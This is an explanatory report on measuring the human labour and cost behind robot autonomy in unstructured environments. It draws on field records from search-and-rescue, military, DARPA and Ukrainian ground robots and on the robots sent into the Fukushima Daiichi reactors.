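# The Cost of Robotic Autonomy in Unstructured Environments: Field Records and Forecasts of Human Physical Labour

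## How the cost of a robot's autonomy is measured

A robot's autonomy is the share of a task that it carries out without a person deciding or steering. This share is meaningful only for a specific task, because a robot that crosses a yard without help may need a person at every door on the way. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot moment by moment from a distance. Most field robots work somewhere between teleoperation and full autonomy, and besides steering them, people plan the job, bring the robot to the site, watch it, free it when it gets stuck and repair it when it breaks.

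How much of this work a robot needs depends heavily on where it operates. *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy* (Kunze, Hawes and colleagues, 2018) leaves factory and warehouse robots out of its survey because most of them already last a long time, typically in surroundings that are fully known and largely controlled by the automated systems themselves. An unstructured environment, by contrast, is a place that nobody built or arranged for the robot, where no one can fully know the terrain, objects and conditions in advance. Forests, collapsed buildings and the sea floor are examples.

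The cost of a robot's autonomy in an unstructured environment is the human work and money needed for each useful hour it operates. This matters to anyone who buys or runs the robots, and to forecasters who disagree about when an economy run largely by AI could do without human physical labour. Most of the terms used to describe this cost come from defence and aerospace engineering.

### Failures and interventions

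A failure is an event that stops a machine from doing its job until someone repairs, restarts or replaces something. The mean time between failures (MTBF) is the number of operating hours divided by the number of failures in those hours. American defence testing customarily estimates MTBF this way, pooling the hours and failures of all the test machines, according to the National Research Council's *Reliability Metrics* (2015). Five failures in 100 hours give an MTBF of 20 hours, whether one robot ran for 100 hours or ten robots ran for ten hours each.

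A robot's mean time between failures (MTBF) depends on which failures are counted. Defence testers may count only failures that end a mission, only "critical" failures, or only those that force an abort, and each choice produces a different mean from the same log. Carlson (2004), in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, put the MTBF of ground robots at between 6 and 20 hours, depending on the criteria for a failure. Comparing machines from different sources is harder still because the terminology varies. SAE International's *Recommended RMS Terms and Parameters* (1995) found more than 2,000 defined terms for reliability and maintenance in the documents reviewed, many with several interpretations.

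Robots also need help when nothing has broken. An intervention is any occasion when a person has to step in, and the mean time between interventions (MTBI) is operating hours divided by the number of interventions. This figure, too, depends heavily on what is counted. In *AutoInspect*, Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues (2024) ran a four-legged Spot robot for 49 days at a robotics test facility in Oxfordshire and logged every change a person made to the system's state. They graded 12 of the 25 interventions as minor (such as editing the map or adding a mission), nine as serious and four as fatal, which meant restarting all the software or the hardware. Excluding the minor ones, they reported an MTBI of 78 hours.

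Whether MTBI is calculated from calendar time or mission time matters even more than which events are counted. Spot spent only 13 hours of those 49 days on missions. In a second deployment, 35 days at the JET fusion reactor, the team counted six serious or fatal interventions and reported an MTBI of 140 hours. That is 35 days of 24 hours divided by six, so it includes the time the robot spent on its charging dock. Using JET's 19.5 mission hours instead gives an MTBI of just over three hours, and the same method gives one hour at the test facility. Calendar time is reasonable for testing software that has to run for weeks, and one fault at the test facility appeared only after heat had built up over a long period. However, it is a poor measure of how much help the robot needs per hour of walking.

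The formula for mean time between interventions (MTBI) also varies. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025), which describes 16 missions in European forests, calculates MTBI as the average length of the periods in which the robot operated autonomously. It counts all of a safety operator's commands within a 10-second window as one intervention. The first mission lasted 576 seconds and had two interventions. Averaging the autonomous periods gives an MTBI of 176 seconds, whereas dividing the length of the whole mission by two would give 288 seconds.

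Studies of robot arms and humanoids often report only a success rate over single attempts, each from a carefully prepared start. *Habilis-β* (Tommoro Robotics, 2026), a paper on a robot-control model, argued that this hides how small errors build up when a robot repeats a task. The company ran a humanoid on a logistics task for an hour without carefully prepared resets, and counted an intervention whenever the robot overran a time limit or an operator aborted the run. The model succeeded in 82.7% of attempts but still needed an intervention every 137 seconds, or about 26 times an hour. A rival model, π0.5, needed one every 46 seconds. A longer time limit would have changed both numbers.

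*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines an intervention rate as the share of time steps in which an intervention is active, averaged over all trials, and notes that this rate is highly sensitive to the threshold at which the system stops or calls a person. Raising the threshold makes the robot look more autonomous, but it may just be making more mistakes without help. An intervention rate should therefore be reported together with a success rate.

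### Availability and the chance of finishing a shift

Mean repair time is the average number of hours between a failure and the machine's return to work. Availability is the share of wanted time in which the machine is fit to work. In the simplest case, where the robot is always either running or under repair:

availability = MTBF ÷ (MTBF + mean repair time)

If a hypothetical tracked robot that carries instruments over rubble has a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 8 hours and each repair takes 10 hours, its availability is 8 ÷ (8 + 10), or 44%. These values are plausible. Carlson and Murphy (2003), in *Reliability analysis of mobile robots*, followed 13 robots over two years and found an average MTBF of 8 hours and availability below 50%.

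If failures occur at a constant rate, a robot with an MTBF of 8 hours will fail during most 8-hour shifts. The chance of running for *t* hours without a failure is exp(−*t* ÷ MTBF). For the invented robot that is exp(−8 ÷ 8), or 37%, so nearly two shifts in three end early. With an MTBF of 78 hours, the chance of completing the shift rises to 90%.

The National Research Council cautions that a constant failure rate is an assumption, which implies that a repair leaves the machine as good as new. In a system with many parts, replacing one may leave the whole "as bad as old", and failures then become more frequent as the hours accumulate. Failures may also cluster. Staniaszek and colleagues found this tendency in their interventions, probably because one bad configuration or hardware fault caused several in a row. The Council concludes that no system has a single true MTBF, because the value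 varies with the conditions, the stresses and the particular machines tested.

### Human hours and money

The maintenance ratio is the number of human hours of repair and servicing per hour of robot operation. IEEE's *Maintenance Manhours Per Usage Time* explains that aerospace engineers use the same ratio for aircraft, dividing the hours of all corrective and preventive work by the hours flown. If the invented robot needs one mechanic for 10 hours of repair for every 8 hours it operates, its ratio is 10 ÷ 8, or 1.25, before any routine servicing.

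Support labour is a wider measure that counts all the human hours behind a robot, including planning, supervision, rescue, repair and logistics. It can be high even when a robot is mostly autonomous. In the forest missions, the robots navigated by themselves for more than 90% of mission time, but one operator supervised each mission and a second followed the robot on foot with a remote control. That is two human hours per robot hour, without counting travel, preparation or repairs. Preparation alone can add many hours. The abstract of a doctoral thesis at the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute describes teams of graduate students or engineers who "coddle" unreliable robots for hours or days before a brief demonstration.

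The robot's hours in the ratio must be counted just as carefully, because a robot can be switched on and fit for work and still achieve nothing. *The STRANDS Project* (2016), which put service robots into everyday workplaces for weeks at a time, tracked an "autonomy percentage" alongside total system lifetime because a robot that does nothing can easily reach a long lifetime. The percentages it lists run from 18% to 54%.

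Putting the pieces together for one year of work:

cost per useful hour = (purchase price ÷ years of life + wages for support labour + parts + transport + losses) ÷ hours of useful work

Losses include property damage, injuries, refunds and robots that are never recovered. Suppose the hypothetical robot costs $120,000 and lasts four years, and its owner wants to use it for 2,000 hours a year. Wages are $40 an hour, parts cost $200 per failure, and transport and losses total $10,000 a year. Planning and logistics take 15 minutes of human work per operating hour, and three-quarters of the operating hours produce useful work. The table varies the MTBF and the number of robots one person can watch, and keeps the repair time at 10 hours.

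| MTBF | Robots per supervisor | Useful hours a year | Human hours per useful hour | Cost per useful hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1 | 667 | 3.3 | $227 |
| 8 hours | 10 | 667 | 2.1 | $179 |
| 78 hours | 1 | 1,330 | 1.8 | $107 |
| 78 hours | 10 | 1,330 | 0.6 | $59 |

With these numbers, cutting supervision to a tenth without reducing breakdowns lowers the cost by about a fifth. Increasing the mean time between failures (MTBF) nearly tenfold halves the cost, mostly because the robot works twice as many useful hours. Supervision then becomes the largest expense. Different wages or repair times would change how much each improvement saves.

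Real operators rarely publish enough to fill in such a table. Purchase prices are the easiest figures to find. *CostNav* (Kim, Seong and colleagues, 2025) builds a cost model of a sidewalk delivery robot from the maker's list prices, public delivery fees, crash reports and municipal replacement rates. It notes that companies disclose limited operating figures in their filings and keep cost breakdowns private. The model covers electricity, repairs, refunds, injuries and property damage, but has no separate term for remote supervisors' wages. Even so, all seven navigation methods tested in simulation lost money. The method with the most successful deliveries completed 70% of its runs to the agreed standard, needed a person to physically recover the robot in 20%, and lost $28.40 a run.

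Even a robot's owner cannot be sure how long it will last. *Profit Maximization for a Robotics-as-a-Service Model* (2025) notes, in discussing replacement decisions, that lifespan data do not exist for units still running when data collection ends. An average over only the robots that have stopped running therefore underestimates lifespan.

Intervention rates are hard to obtain. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American driverless-vehicle companies about the remote staff who advise their vehicles in difficult situations. All seven refused to disclose how often those staff step in, according to the office's 2026 report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that number, outsiders cannot work out how much support labour goes into a driverless mile.

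### Deciding and upkeep

Roboticists usually measure autonomy by the decisions a robot makes for itself, such as where to go, what to pick up and when to stop. Independence in upkeep is a separate property, the extent to which a robot can keep working without anyone cleaning, charging, restarting or mending it. A robot can be strong in one and weak in the other. The longest STRANDS run lasted 28 days and ended when the robot's motors stopped responding to commands, which its planning software could not fix. By contrast, scientists on Earth refined the schedule of NASA's Opportunity rover every day, according to Kunze and colleagues, but the rover passed 5,000 days on Mars, where no mechanic could reach it.

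Someone can advise a robot from another continent and divide their attention among several machines, but a seized joint usually needs someone on site. *Introducing M* (2026), a paper on the design of a social robot, reports that keeping hardware reliable during long studies in homes, schools and care settings takes substantial effort, and that remote maintenance is so rare that faults require a visit. Better software can quickly reduce the need for remote advice, but it reduces repair work only where the fault lies in software or another machine can do the repair.

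### Biases in field records

Operators and researchers have good reasons to emphasise a robot's longest run, which attracts more attention than the mean and can be much longer. Staniaszek and colleagues reported both. At the test facility, the longest period without a serious or fatal intervention was 14 days, while the mean was 78 hours. Short trials also make a robot look better than it is. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) advises teams to log docking misses, network drops and recovery times from the first day, because long deployments reveal maintenance burdens that short ones rarely expose.

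Averages from small fleets are imprecise. The MTBI of 140 hours at JET comes from one robot and six interventions. If interventions occurred independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 64 to 380 hours, and clustering widens it further. Defence programmes also have too little data, since a single machine is sometimes tested for fewer hours than the required MTBF.

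People also choose where the robots go. In summer, undergrowth about a metre high kept the forest researchers from returning to one of their English plots, so they worked near a road where it reached half that height. In Switzerland, dense foliage made much of the forest impassable to the robot, so they picked a sparser plot. Their intervention rates therefore describe only the parts of a forest that a legged robot can enter.

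Published records can also overstate the current machine's failure rate, because many come from prototypes and the people who log a fault often go on to remove it. A firmware update fixed the STRANDS motor fault. Serious and fatal interventions on the Spot system fell from 13 at the test facility to six at JET, and none of the six came from its core systems.

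## Search-and-rescue and military ground robots

Rescue teams and armies send ground robots into collapsed buildings, tunnels and streets where a bomb may be hidden. A common estimate of these robots' mean time between failures (MTBF) is 6 to 20 hours. It comes from studies that Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy of the University of South Florida published between 2003 and 2005, so the robots they studied are now more than twenty years old.

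### The Carlson and Murphy studies

In 2003, Carlson and Murphy analysed 13 robots of seven models from three manufacturers. *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) extended the record to 15 robots and three years.

Two other publications pooled earlier work. For her thesis, Carlson took 44 representative failures from 13 studies of robots in urban search and rescue and urban combat. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) used ten studies of 15 models of unmanned ground vehicle. Eight were field tests by an evaluation office at Fort Leonard Wood, a US Army base. The others were the two-year record of 13 robots and a study of the robots used at the World Trade Center in 2001.

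| Evidence | Published | MTBF | Main sources of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 robots, two years | 2003 | 8 hours | platform 42%, control system 29% (field robots only) |
| 15 robots, three years | 2004 | 24 hours | control system 32%, then the mechanical platform |
| 44 failures from 13 studies | 2004 | 6 to 20 hours | effectors and control system |
| Ten studies of 15 models | 2005 | 6 to 20 hours | effectors 50% in one study, control system 54% in another |

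The platform is the vehicle itself, and effectors are the parts that move it or handle objects, such as tracks and grippers.

Adding another year of data and two robots to the first record tripled its mean time between failures (MTBF) to 24 hours, above the range that Carlson and Murphy still gave in 2005. Carlson and colleagues warned against relying on any of these averages, because times between failures, repair times and downtime varied too widely for the averages to predict future failures reliably. Availability also stayed low, at 54%. On the simplest calculation, that availability and the 24-hour MTBF imply about 20 hours out of service per failure.

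Carlson's thesis also set out a taxonomy that disaster roboticists still use. It divides failures into physical ones, which arise within the robot, and human ones. Human failures are either mistakes, where the operator chooses the wrong action, or slips, where the operator attempts the right action but fails to carry it out. Slips were more common. A failure is terminal if it ends the mission and non-terminal if it only delays or degrades it.

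The taxonomy also records whether a crew can repair the fault in the field, which greatly affects cost. In two of the thesis's sources, crews could fix two-thirds of the failures on the spot, while the rest had to wait for a workshop or a replacement. Even a repairable fault usually stopped work, and in one source 94% of failures suspended the robot's task until someone finished the repair. Recurring causes included unstable control systems, parts tested in too narrow a range of conditions, and radio links too short or too slow for cities.

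### The World Trade Center, 2001

*Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) describes the first known use of robots in urban search and rescue. Four teams from Murphy's university, the US Navy and two robot makers worked at the World Trade Center from 11 to 21 September 2001, under the newly formed Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR). People teleoperated every robot. The models used most were the size of a shoebox and received power and commands through a cable, so each needed one person to steer and another to handle the cable.

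A video analysis that Murphy cites found that the cable handler pulled the cable an average of 7.75 times per run to keep it from tangling, and another 9.25 times to help the robot over an obstacle or deeper into the rubble. Together, that is more than two pulls a minute. If each pull counts as an intervention, the mean time between interventions (MTBI) was under 30 seconds.

Rescue officers called the robots out eight times and used them on four of those occasions, to search eight voids. The average stay in a void was 6 minutes 44 seconds. On the night of 18 September, two robots failed one after the other in the same void. Members of the nine-person group fetched a spare from their base four miles away and used its parts to mend both. The group searched for 13 minutes of its 12-hour shift, which is about 500 person-hours of work per hour of searching. It spent most of the shift waiting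 for safe access, and human search teams also often spent a whole shift without getting onto the pile, so the ratio reflects the disaster site much more than the quality of the robots.

The only wireless robot on the pile lost its radio link seven minutes into its run. Its crew tried to haul it out by a safety rope, but the rope broke and nobody recovered the robot. Based on the average time per void, the robots spent about 54 minutes inside eight voids. In that time the teams lost one robot and at least two others broke down, which gives an MTBF of about 20 minutes. The MTBF would be many times longer if it included the hours the robots spent switched on and waiting nearby.

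### Later disasters

Murphy later tracked robot use at disasters worldwide. Her book *Disaster Robotics* covers 34 incidents between 2001 and 2013, according to Robohub's *New book on disaster robotics* (2014). CRASAR's *Summary of 47 Known Disaster Robot Deployments 2001-2015* (2015) extends the count. These tallies mix ground, aerial and marine robots and count incidents rather than operating hours, so they cannot be used to calculate an MTBF.

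In an Emergency Management interview, *How robots are changing disaster response and recovery*, Murphy said that the 34 incidents included 13 terminal failures and that human error accounted for about 51% of cases. The percentage may cover a larger set, since no whole number of failures out of 13 comes to 51%. She attributed the errors to designers, whose interfaces had not given operators the information they needed to make better decisions.

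It can be hard to classify a failure as human or physical. Murphy, Manzini and Peres (2024), in *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, counted 51 human errors in 34 drone missions after Hurricane Ian in 2022. Four missions failed outright. In three of them, a software bug had ruined the data, but the researchers classed the failure as human because the crew had not flown again with another program. An engineer looking for product faults might have classed them as software failures.

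Ground robots also became a smaller part of disaster work. Murphy recalled that responders used only ground robots until 2005, but by 2011 almost every disaster involved drones. The ground robots that were used still needed specialists. *Lessons from Robot-Assisted Disaster Response Deployments* (2022) describes a German task force, working with the Dortmund fire brigade, in which researchers still operated the robots. After an apartment block collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, Murphy said the first phase of a response almost always requires teleoperation, because people want to watch in real time as they look for victims. Responders did not want full autonomy at that stage, "if ever", she told Robotics 24/7.

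### The DARPA challenges

Two competitions run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested more advanced robots in front of observers. The DARPA Robotics Challenge of 2015 gave each robot an hour to complete eight tasks, including driving a car, opening a door, turning a valve and cutting a hole with a power tool. The organisers degraded the radio link to imitate a disaster. Of the 23 teams, 19 scored points and ten earned more than half the available points, according to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*.

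*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, compiles the teams' own explanations of what went wrong. Operators on all of the top six teams made major errors that led to a fall, a long delay, a reset or a failed task. People had to physically rescue many robots, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again. Several teams had software bugs that extensive testing on replicas of the course had not revealed. The researchers concluded that robots are useless for disaster recovery if people have to rescue them, and that none of the entrants could have coped with a site like the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant.

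Atkeson's team, from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University, used Atlas, a humanoid built by Boston Dynamics. The team was the only one to attempt every task without a fall or a physical rescue, according to ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*. Yet Atkeson and colleagues put their robot's mean time between failures at "hours or, at most, days". They could not repair it themselves, so they often ran it with broken parts. Its two electric forearms rarely worked at the same time.

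An unreliable robot could have completed the contest without a failure because the runs were short. With a mean time between failures of 8 hours and a constant failure rate, a robot has a 78% chance of getting through two one-hour runs without a failure.

In the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge in 2021, robot teams searched an underground course for 40 hidden objects. Much of the navigation was now autonomous. The winning team found 23 objects in an hour with four legged robots and one human supervisor, who spent most of the time checking what the robots had detected. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) reports that the robots were operating for between 31% and 69% of their time on the course, with an average of 49% when weighted by each robot's time there. These figures don't measure availability, because the robots spent some of the remaining time waiting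 for instructions. In a practice run, one robot caught its foot in a railway track and drew so much current trying to keep walking that it shut down.

Another entrant, Team CoSTAR, brought eight robots but deployed them as planned in only one of its three runs. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) reports unexpected failures in the robots' locomotion systems during the final round. The team attributed its deployment problems to pandemic restrictions, which had kept it away from its laboratory and robots.

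Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) measured how much a human operator contributes in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, running twelve half-hour missions on a course modelled on the challenge. The robots found 94% of the objects when an operator was free to redirect them and 84% without one. Even in the "full autonomy" missions, a safety observer followed each robot on foot, ready to stop it, and an operator confirmed each detection. That makes four people for a team of three robots, or 1.3 human hours per robot hour.

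Robinson and colleagues reported one safety event per 563 minutes of robot time with an operator and one per 371 minutes without. These intervals look about twice as long as they should be. Each condition had six half-hour missions with three or four robots each, for a total of 570 robot-minutes. There were two events with an operator and three without, so the intervals come to 285 and 190 minutes. Five events are too few to show that the operator made the robots safer. Most of the events were mishaps such as a fall into a ditch, but in one case the observers stopped a robot before it could fall from a ramp.

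### American military robots

By 2010 the US Army had deployed more than 8,000 ground robots, many of them to inspect and disarm roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. In *A New Breed of Robot Emerges*, Tilbury and Ulsoy (2010) repeated the 6-to-20-hour range and said they had heard similar reports when they visited the Army's robot repair facility in Michigan. They wrote that designers were aiming for a mean time between failures of 100 hours, but that most robots achieved about 20 hours or less. Their account gives the older figure some support, though it rests on conversations rather than published test results.

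An MTBF of 20 hours was a modest handicap because a portable robot's battery lasted little more than an hour. At a constant failure rate, the robot would complete 95% of one-hour missions without a failure. The Army also had repair shops behind the front. Skinner, writing for the defence publisher Shephard Media during the war in Afghanistan, quoted the Army's programme manager as saying that combat had destroyed some 800 robots, while thousands had returned to action after repair. Some of the repaired robots must have had battle damage, so even these figures do not fully separate enemy action from breakdown.

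Support labour included more than repairs. Tilbury and Ulsoy noted that demanding tasks could take several operators per robot, and that in combat a unit might need extra soldiers to guard an operator focused on a small screen.

### Ukraine

Ukraine's armed forces now use ground robots on a far larger scale, mainly to carry supplies to the front and bring back the wounded. They recorded 7,511 such missions in January 2026 and more than four times as many in October (Farrell, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, 2026). The number of units using the robots rose from 67 in November 2025 to 167 in March 2026 (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March*, 2026).

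Many of these robots do not last long enough for MTBF to matter much. *Ground robots*, a compilation on a personal website and therefore a weak source, estimates that a logistics robot costs $15,000 to $20,000 and survives seven or eight missions. The vehicle alone would then cost roughly $1,900 to $2,900 per mission. At that rate, October's missions would have used up around 4,200 robots. The same compilation puts Ukraine's orders for the first half of 2026 at 25,000, or about 4,200 a month, so losses on this scale are at least possible.

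Official loss figures are hard to reconcile. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but its General Staff's separate tally since 2022 stood at only 3,213 on 23 November (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The larger number may include robots that were damaged but not destroyed. Losses also depend heavily on the mission. Ukraine sent 28 armed robots against Russian lines without any soldiers, and Russian drones defeated the attack (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*).

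Breakdowns and strandings are much harder to trace. *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a robot that went back to work only because two passing cyclists pulled it out with a rope. Under fire, a stuck robot would be an easy target, and its loss would probably count as enemy action even though the mud had stopped it. Early destruction also hides mechanical weakness, because if a drone destroys a robot on its eighth mission, no one learns when its gearbox would have failed. The monthly mission counts leave out driving hours, breakdowns, and the work of crews and mechanics.

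Some of that work is skilled, and Small Wars Journal reports that training operators is harder than it looks. Armies accept these drawbacks because the alternative is to send a soldier into danger. A civilian user without that danger to avoid would need a robot that lasted far longer.

### Whether 6 to 20 hours still describes these machines

Some of the evidence behind the range dates from the 1990s. One of the Fort Leonard Wood tests, published in 1997, recorded 35 failures in 32 days. Most later figures measure something else. Most of the safety events in Robinson's missions were not breakdowns, and the Spot robot's MTBI of 78 hours includes time on its dock.

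*Results of the Survey Failures in Robotics and Intelligent Systems* (Wienke and Wrede, 2017) provides more comparable data, from a January 2015 survey in which robot developers reported MTBF directly in hours of operation. The answers fell into two groups, one ranging from minutes to a few hours and the other from days to weeks. The second group may have included idle time despite the instructions, or may have worked with more mature machines. Respondents named hardware as the most frequent cause of failure, ahead of configuration and coordination problems. The survey did not list the environment as a possible cause, but eight people wrote it in. With only 61 complete responses, mostly from university researchers working from memory, the survey is weak evidence about commercial or military robots.

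The 6-to-20-hour range therefore best describes small, mostly teleoperated robots from the 1990s and early 2000s. Reports from the Army's repair facility suggest that it still roughly held in 2010, and the Atlas humanoid of 2015 may have been no better. Applying the range to a ground robot built in 2026 is an assumption that could be wrong in either direction, since a mature commercial machine may run much longer between failures and a cheap expendable one may not. Testing it would require a log of driving hours, failures and repair times for a current model. Ukraine's armed forces are well placed to keep such a log because they run some 30,000 missions a month.

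## Robots inside the Fukushima Daiichi reactors

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the fuel in three reactors melted. The fuel and its metal cladding later solidified into highly radioactive debris. World Nuclear News, in *Fuel debris removal from Fukushima reactors delayed*, puts the total at 880 tonnes. By October 2026, the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had removed about 0.9 grams in two rounds, according to Jiji Press in *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026), or roughly a billionth of the total.

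TEPCO wanted these first samples for analysis and aimed to collect less than 3 grams in the first trial, so the tiny fraction removed is weak evidence of how much a robot could lift. The years of preparation behind each sample are more informative. Each reactor's fuel originally sat in a steel pressure vessel, inside a larger containment vessel, inside the reactor building. People can enter parts of the building for short periods, but nobody can enter the damaged containment vessels, so a robot that fails there has to get out by itself or be pulled out by its cable.

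| Machine | Task | Time | What went wrong | Fuel removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quince, 2011 | Survey the reactor buildings | Six missions in about four months | Cable failed | None |
| Shape-changing robot, 2015 | Inspect Unit 1 containment | About 3 hours | Operators lost control | None |
| Crawling robot, 2017 | Look beneath the Unit 2 pressure vessel | About 7 hours | Obstacles blocked it | None |
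| Telescopic device, 2024 and 2025 | Take samples from Unit 2 | About a week each way | Pipes in the wrong order, then two dead cameras | 0.9 g in total |
| Small drones, 2026 | Map the inside of Unit 3 | 21 flights, after months of preparation | No loss reported | None |
| Robotic arm, 2026 | Clear a path, map and sample Unit 2 | Nine years of preparation for about six months inside | Cameras and a joint failed before entry | None yet |

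### The first robots and the loss of Quince

Japan had few suitable robots ready when the accident happened. Fitzpatrick (2013), writing in Fortune, blamed institutional failings for the absence of machines that some people had expected to be available. Engineers tested Quince, a tracked rescue robot, under radiation and modified it several times before it reached the plant in June 2011, according to *Japan's Robots*, an article on Nippon.com. Quince filmed the inside of the buildings, measured radiation and collected dust.

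On 20 October 2011, the robot Quince climbed to the top floor of the Unit 2 reactor building. Its communication cable failed on the way back and left it stranded on the third floor. Robots there needed cables for a dependable link because thick concrete walls block radio. But a cable drags around every corner and stair the robot has passed. At the World Trade Center, a person stood behind each robot to free its cable, but radiation in the reactor buildings prevented anyone from doing that for long.

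Nuclear Engineering International reported that Quince measured 9 millisieverts an hour on the first floor and 40 on the third during that last survey. The sievert measures radiation dose by its likely harm to people. Japanese rules limit nuclear workers to 50 millisieverts a year, so a person sent to fetch the robot would have reached that limit after 75 minutes on the third floor. TEPCO left the robot there, and two improved successors arrived in February 2012.

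### Into the containment vessels

The first robot to drive around inside a containment vessel entered Unit 1 on 10 April 2015. Hitachi had designed it to change shape so it could pass through a narrow pipe and then crawl over the floor beyond. Operators lost control of it after about three hours, when it had inspected 14 of 18 planned points. They spent the weekend trying to recover it, then decided to cut its cables. TEPCO also postponed sending in a second robot by another route, according to IBTimes UK in *Hitachi GE robot snake in Fukushima Daiichi*.

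In February 2017, TEPCO sent a robot into Unit 2 to inspect the area directly beneath the pressure vessel. Deposits and obstacles left little clear surface to drive on. The Japan Times (2017) reported that the robot entered at 7:50 a.m., and that after 3 p.m. TEPCO gave up on reaching the target and later cut the cable. The meltdown had changed the layout the robot was built for, and no drawing could show where the debris had settled. TEPCO still valued the mission for its radiation readings and images, which it needed to plan the next one.

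These two missions cannot be used to calculate a mean time between failures. They are well known because each ended with an abandoned robot, and an average based on them would leave out the hours worked by robots that returned.

Drones don't have to cross the reactor floor. Two of them flew inside a reactor for the first time in 2024, but the second day of flights was cancelled because equipment failed, according to AP in *First drone probe of melted fuel inside Fukushima Daiichi reactor halted*. A later campaign in Unit 3 went much better. Before the flights, TEPCO finished lowering the water level inside the containment vessel in October 2025 and installing the launch equipment in late November. The drones had to enter through an existing opening, so they measured only 130 by 120 by 40 millimetres (TEPCO, 2025).

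Small drones made 21 flights in March 2026. Engineers used the video to build a three-dimensional map and found a hole up to three metres wide in the bottom of the pressure vessel, as Kommersant reported in *В корпусе третьего реактора «Фукусимы-1» обнаружили трехметровую прожженную дыру* (2026). TEPCO plans to remove debris through the hole. Small drones can therefore gather valuable information at modest risk, but they cannot cut a rail or carry away a tonne of debris.

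### The trial removals of 2024 and 2025

TEPCO had planned to start removing debris in late 2021 with a long robotic arm, but the arm fell behind schedule, and deposits blocked part of the opening it was meant to use to enter Unit 2. TEPCO therefore switched to a telescopic device that can work even if some of the deposits remain. The industry body JAIF said the device had proven performance, but Japan's nuclear regulator still had to examine the change of plan.

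Workers had to push the telescopic device into place with five pipes, each 1.5 metres long. On 22 August 2024 they noticed that the pipes were in the wrong order. They could not correct the mistake within their time limit for radiation exposure, so TEPCO stopped the job, Nuclear Engineering International reported. In Carlson's taxonomy of robot failures, this was a human slip. It delayed the work by nearly three weeks, though in an ordinary building it might have taken an hour to fix.

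Once under way, the device needed about a week to reach the debris and another to come out, because operators had to steer it around obstacles. In September two of its cameras stopped working and TEPCO suspended the attempt again. The first sample came out in November, eleven weeks into a job with about two weeks of planned travel.

Before the second attempt, in April 2025, TEPCO fitted a new camera and made the tip of the device steadier. Workers also trained intensively on the order of the pipes and on the camera problem, according to The Independent. The device then collected debris one or two metres closer to the centre of the reactor. Because TEPCO used the same machine twice, it could correct faults that the first attempt had exposed, which it could not do with most of the earlier robots.

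### The robotic arm

The arm is 22 metres long, weighs 4.6 tonnes and moves on 18 axes. The International Research Institute for Nuclear Decommissioning (IRID), a Japanese research association, has worked on the project since 2017. Its British partner, Veolia Nuclear Solutions, had developed the underlying technology to maintain fusion reactors. Manufacturing began in the UK in autumn 2018, and the arm arrived in Japan in July 2021 but did not reach the plant until 7 April 2026, according to IRID's *Project for Development of Technology for Detailed Investigation inside Primary Containment Vessel* (2026).

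The building determined much of the arm's design. The arm has to reach a point 10 metres ahead of the opening and 5 metres below it, but the building admits only equipment up to 8 metres long (IRID, *アクセス・調査装置（ロボットアーム）*, 2022). The arm therefore folds, and it also has to pass through the opening with a gap of only 10 to 20 millimetres. No existing product met these requirements, and another reactor would probably have different ones.

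Engineers finished testing the arm on a full-scale replica of the site in February 2025. By then some of its parts had deteriorated with age, and the engineers had to replace them before the arm had worked in a reactor. Radiation tests then showed that some of its cameras did not meet the manufacturer's specification. The team could not get spares, so it switched to another camera model.

Another fault appeared after the arm was installed at the plant. TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (July 2026) describes a brake in one of the joints that would not release. The brake holds the joint still when the power is off. Switching on the power should cancel the pull of a permanent magnet, so that a spring can draw a metal plate away and free the motor. Engineers found no electrical fault, and neither a higher voltage nor vibration freed the plate. They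 concluded that the motor needed replacing. Technicians had already replaced this joint's drive during maintenance, and the new one had passed its tests.

TEPCO put the arm into the containment vessel on 2 October 2026, about nine weeks after that report. The arm's first tasks are to cut away rails and cables with high-pressure water and to collect images and three-dimensional data. TEPCO expects the whole programme to take about half a year and to remove several grams of debris in 2027.

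The arm has little autonomy. It follows movement programs that engineers have tested on replicas, while operators in a remote control room watch its position on camera and in a virtual model. Its repair system is unusual. The arm sits in a sealed metal enclosure with a two-armed manipulator, which people teleoperate to change the arm's cameras and tools, so they can make some repairs without sending anyone near it.

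The July report also describes failures that such repairs could not fix. If the motor at the arm's tip fails, TEPCO plans to cut off the tip, recover the rest and end the investigation. If both the arm and the manipulator fail, TEPCO may have to cut the arm away, which would take a long time. Operators monitor the motors' current so that they can withdraw the arm before a fault becomes serious. They have also confirmed on a replica that they can withdraw the arm if every camera stops working.

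### What radiation does to a robot

Gamma rays release electric charge inside the insulating layers of a chip. Some of the charge stays trapped, so transistors switch at the wrong voltage or leak current until the circuit fails. Radiation can also darken lenses and make cable insulation brittle. Cameras are especially vulnerable because they need both electronics and clear optics, and they must be near the work. Engineers can often keep a robot's computer outside and connect it by cable.

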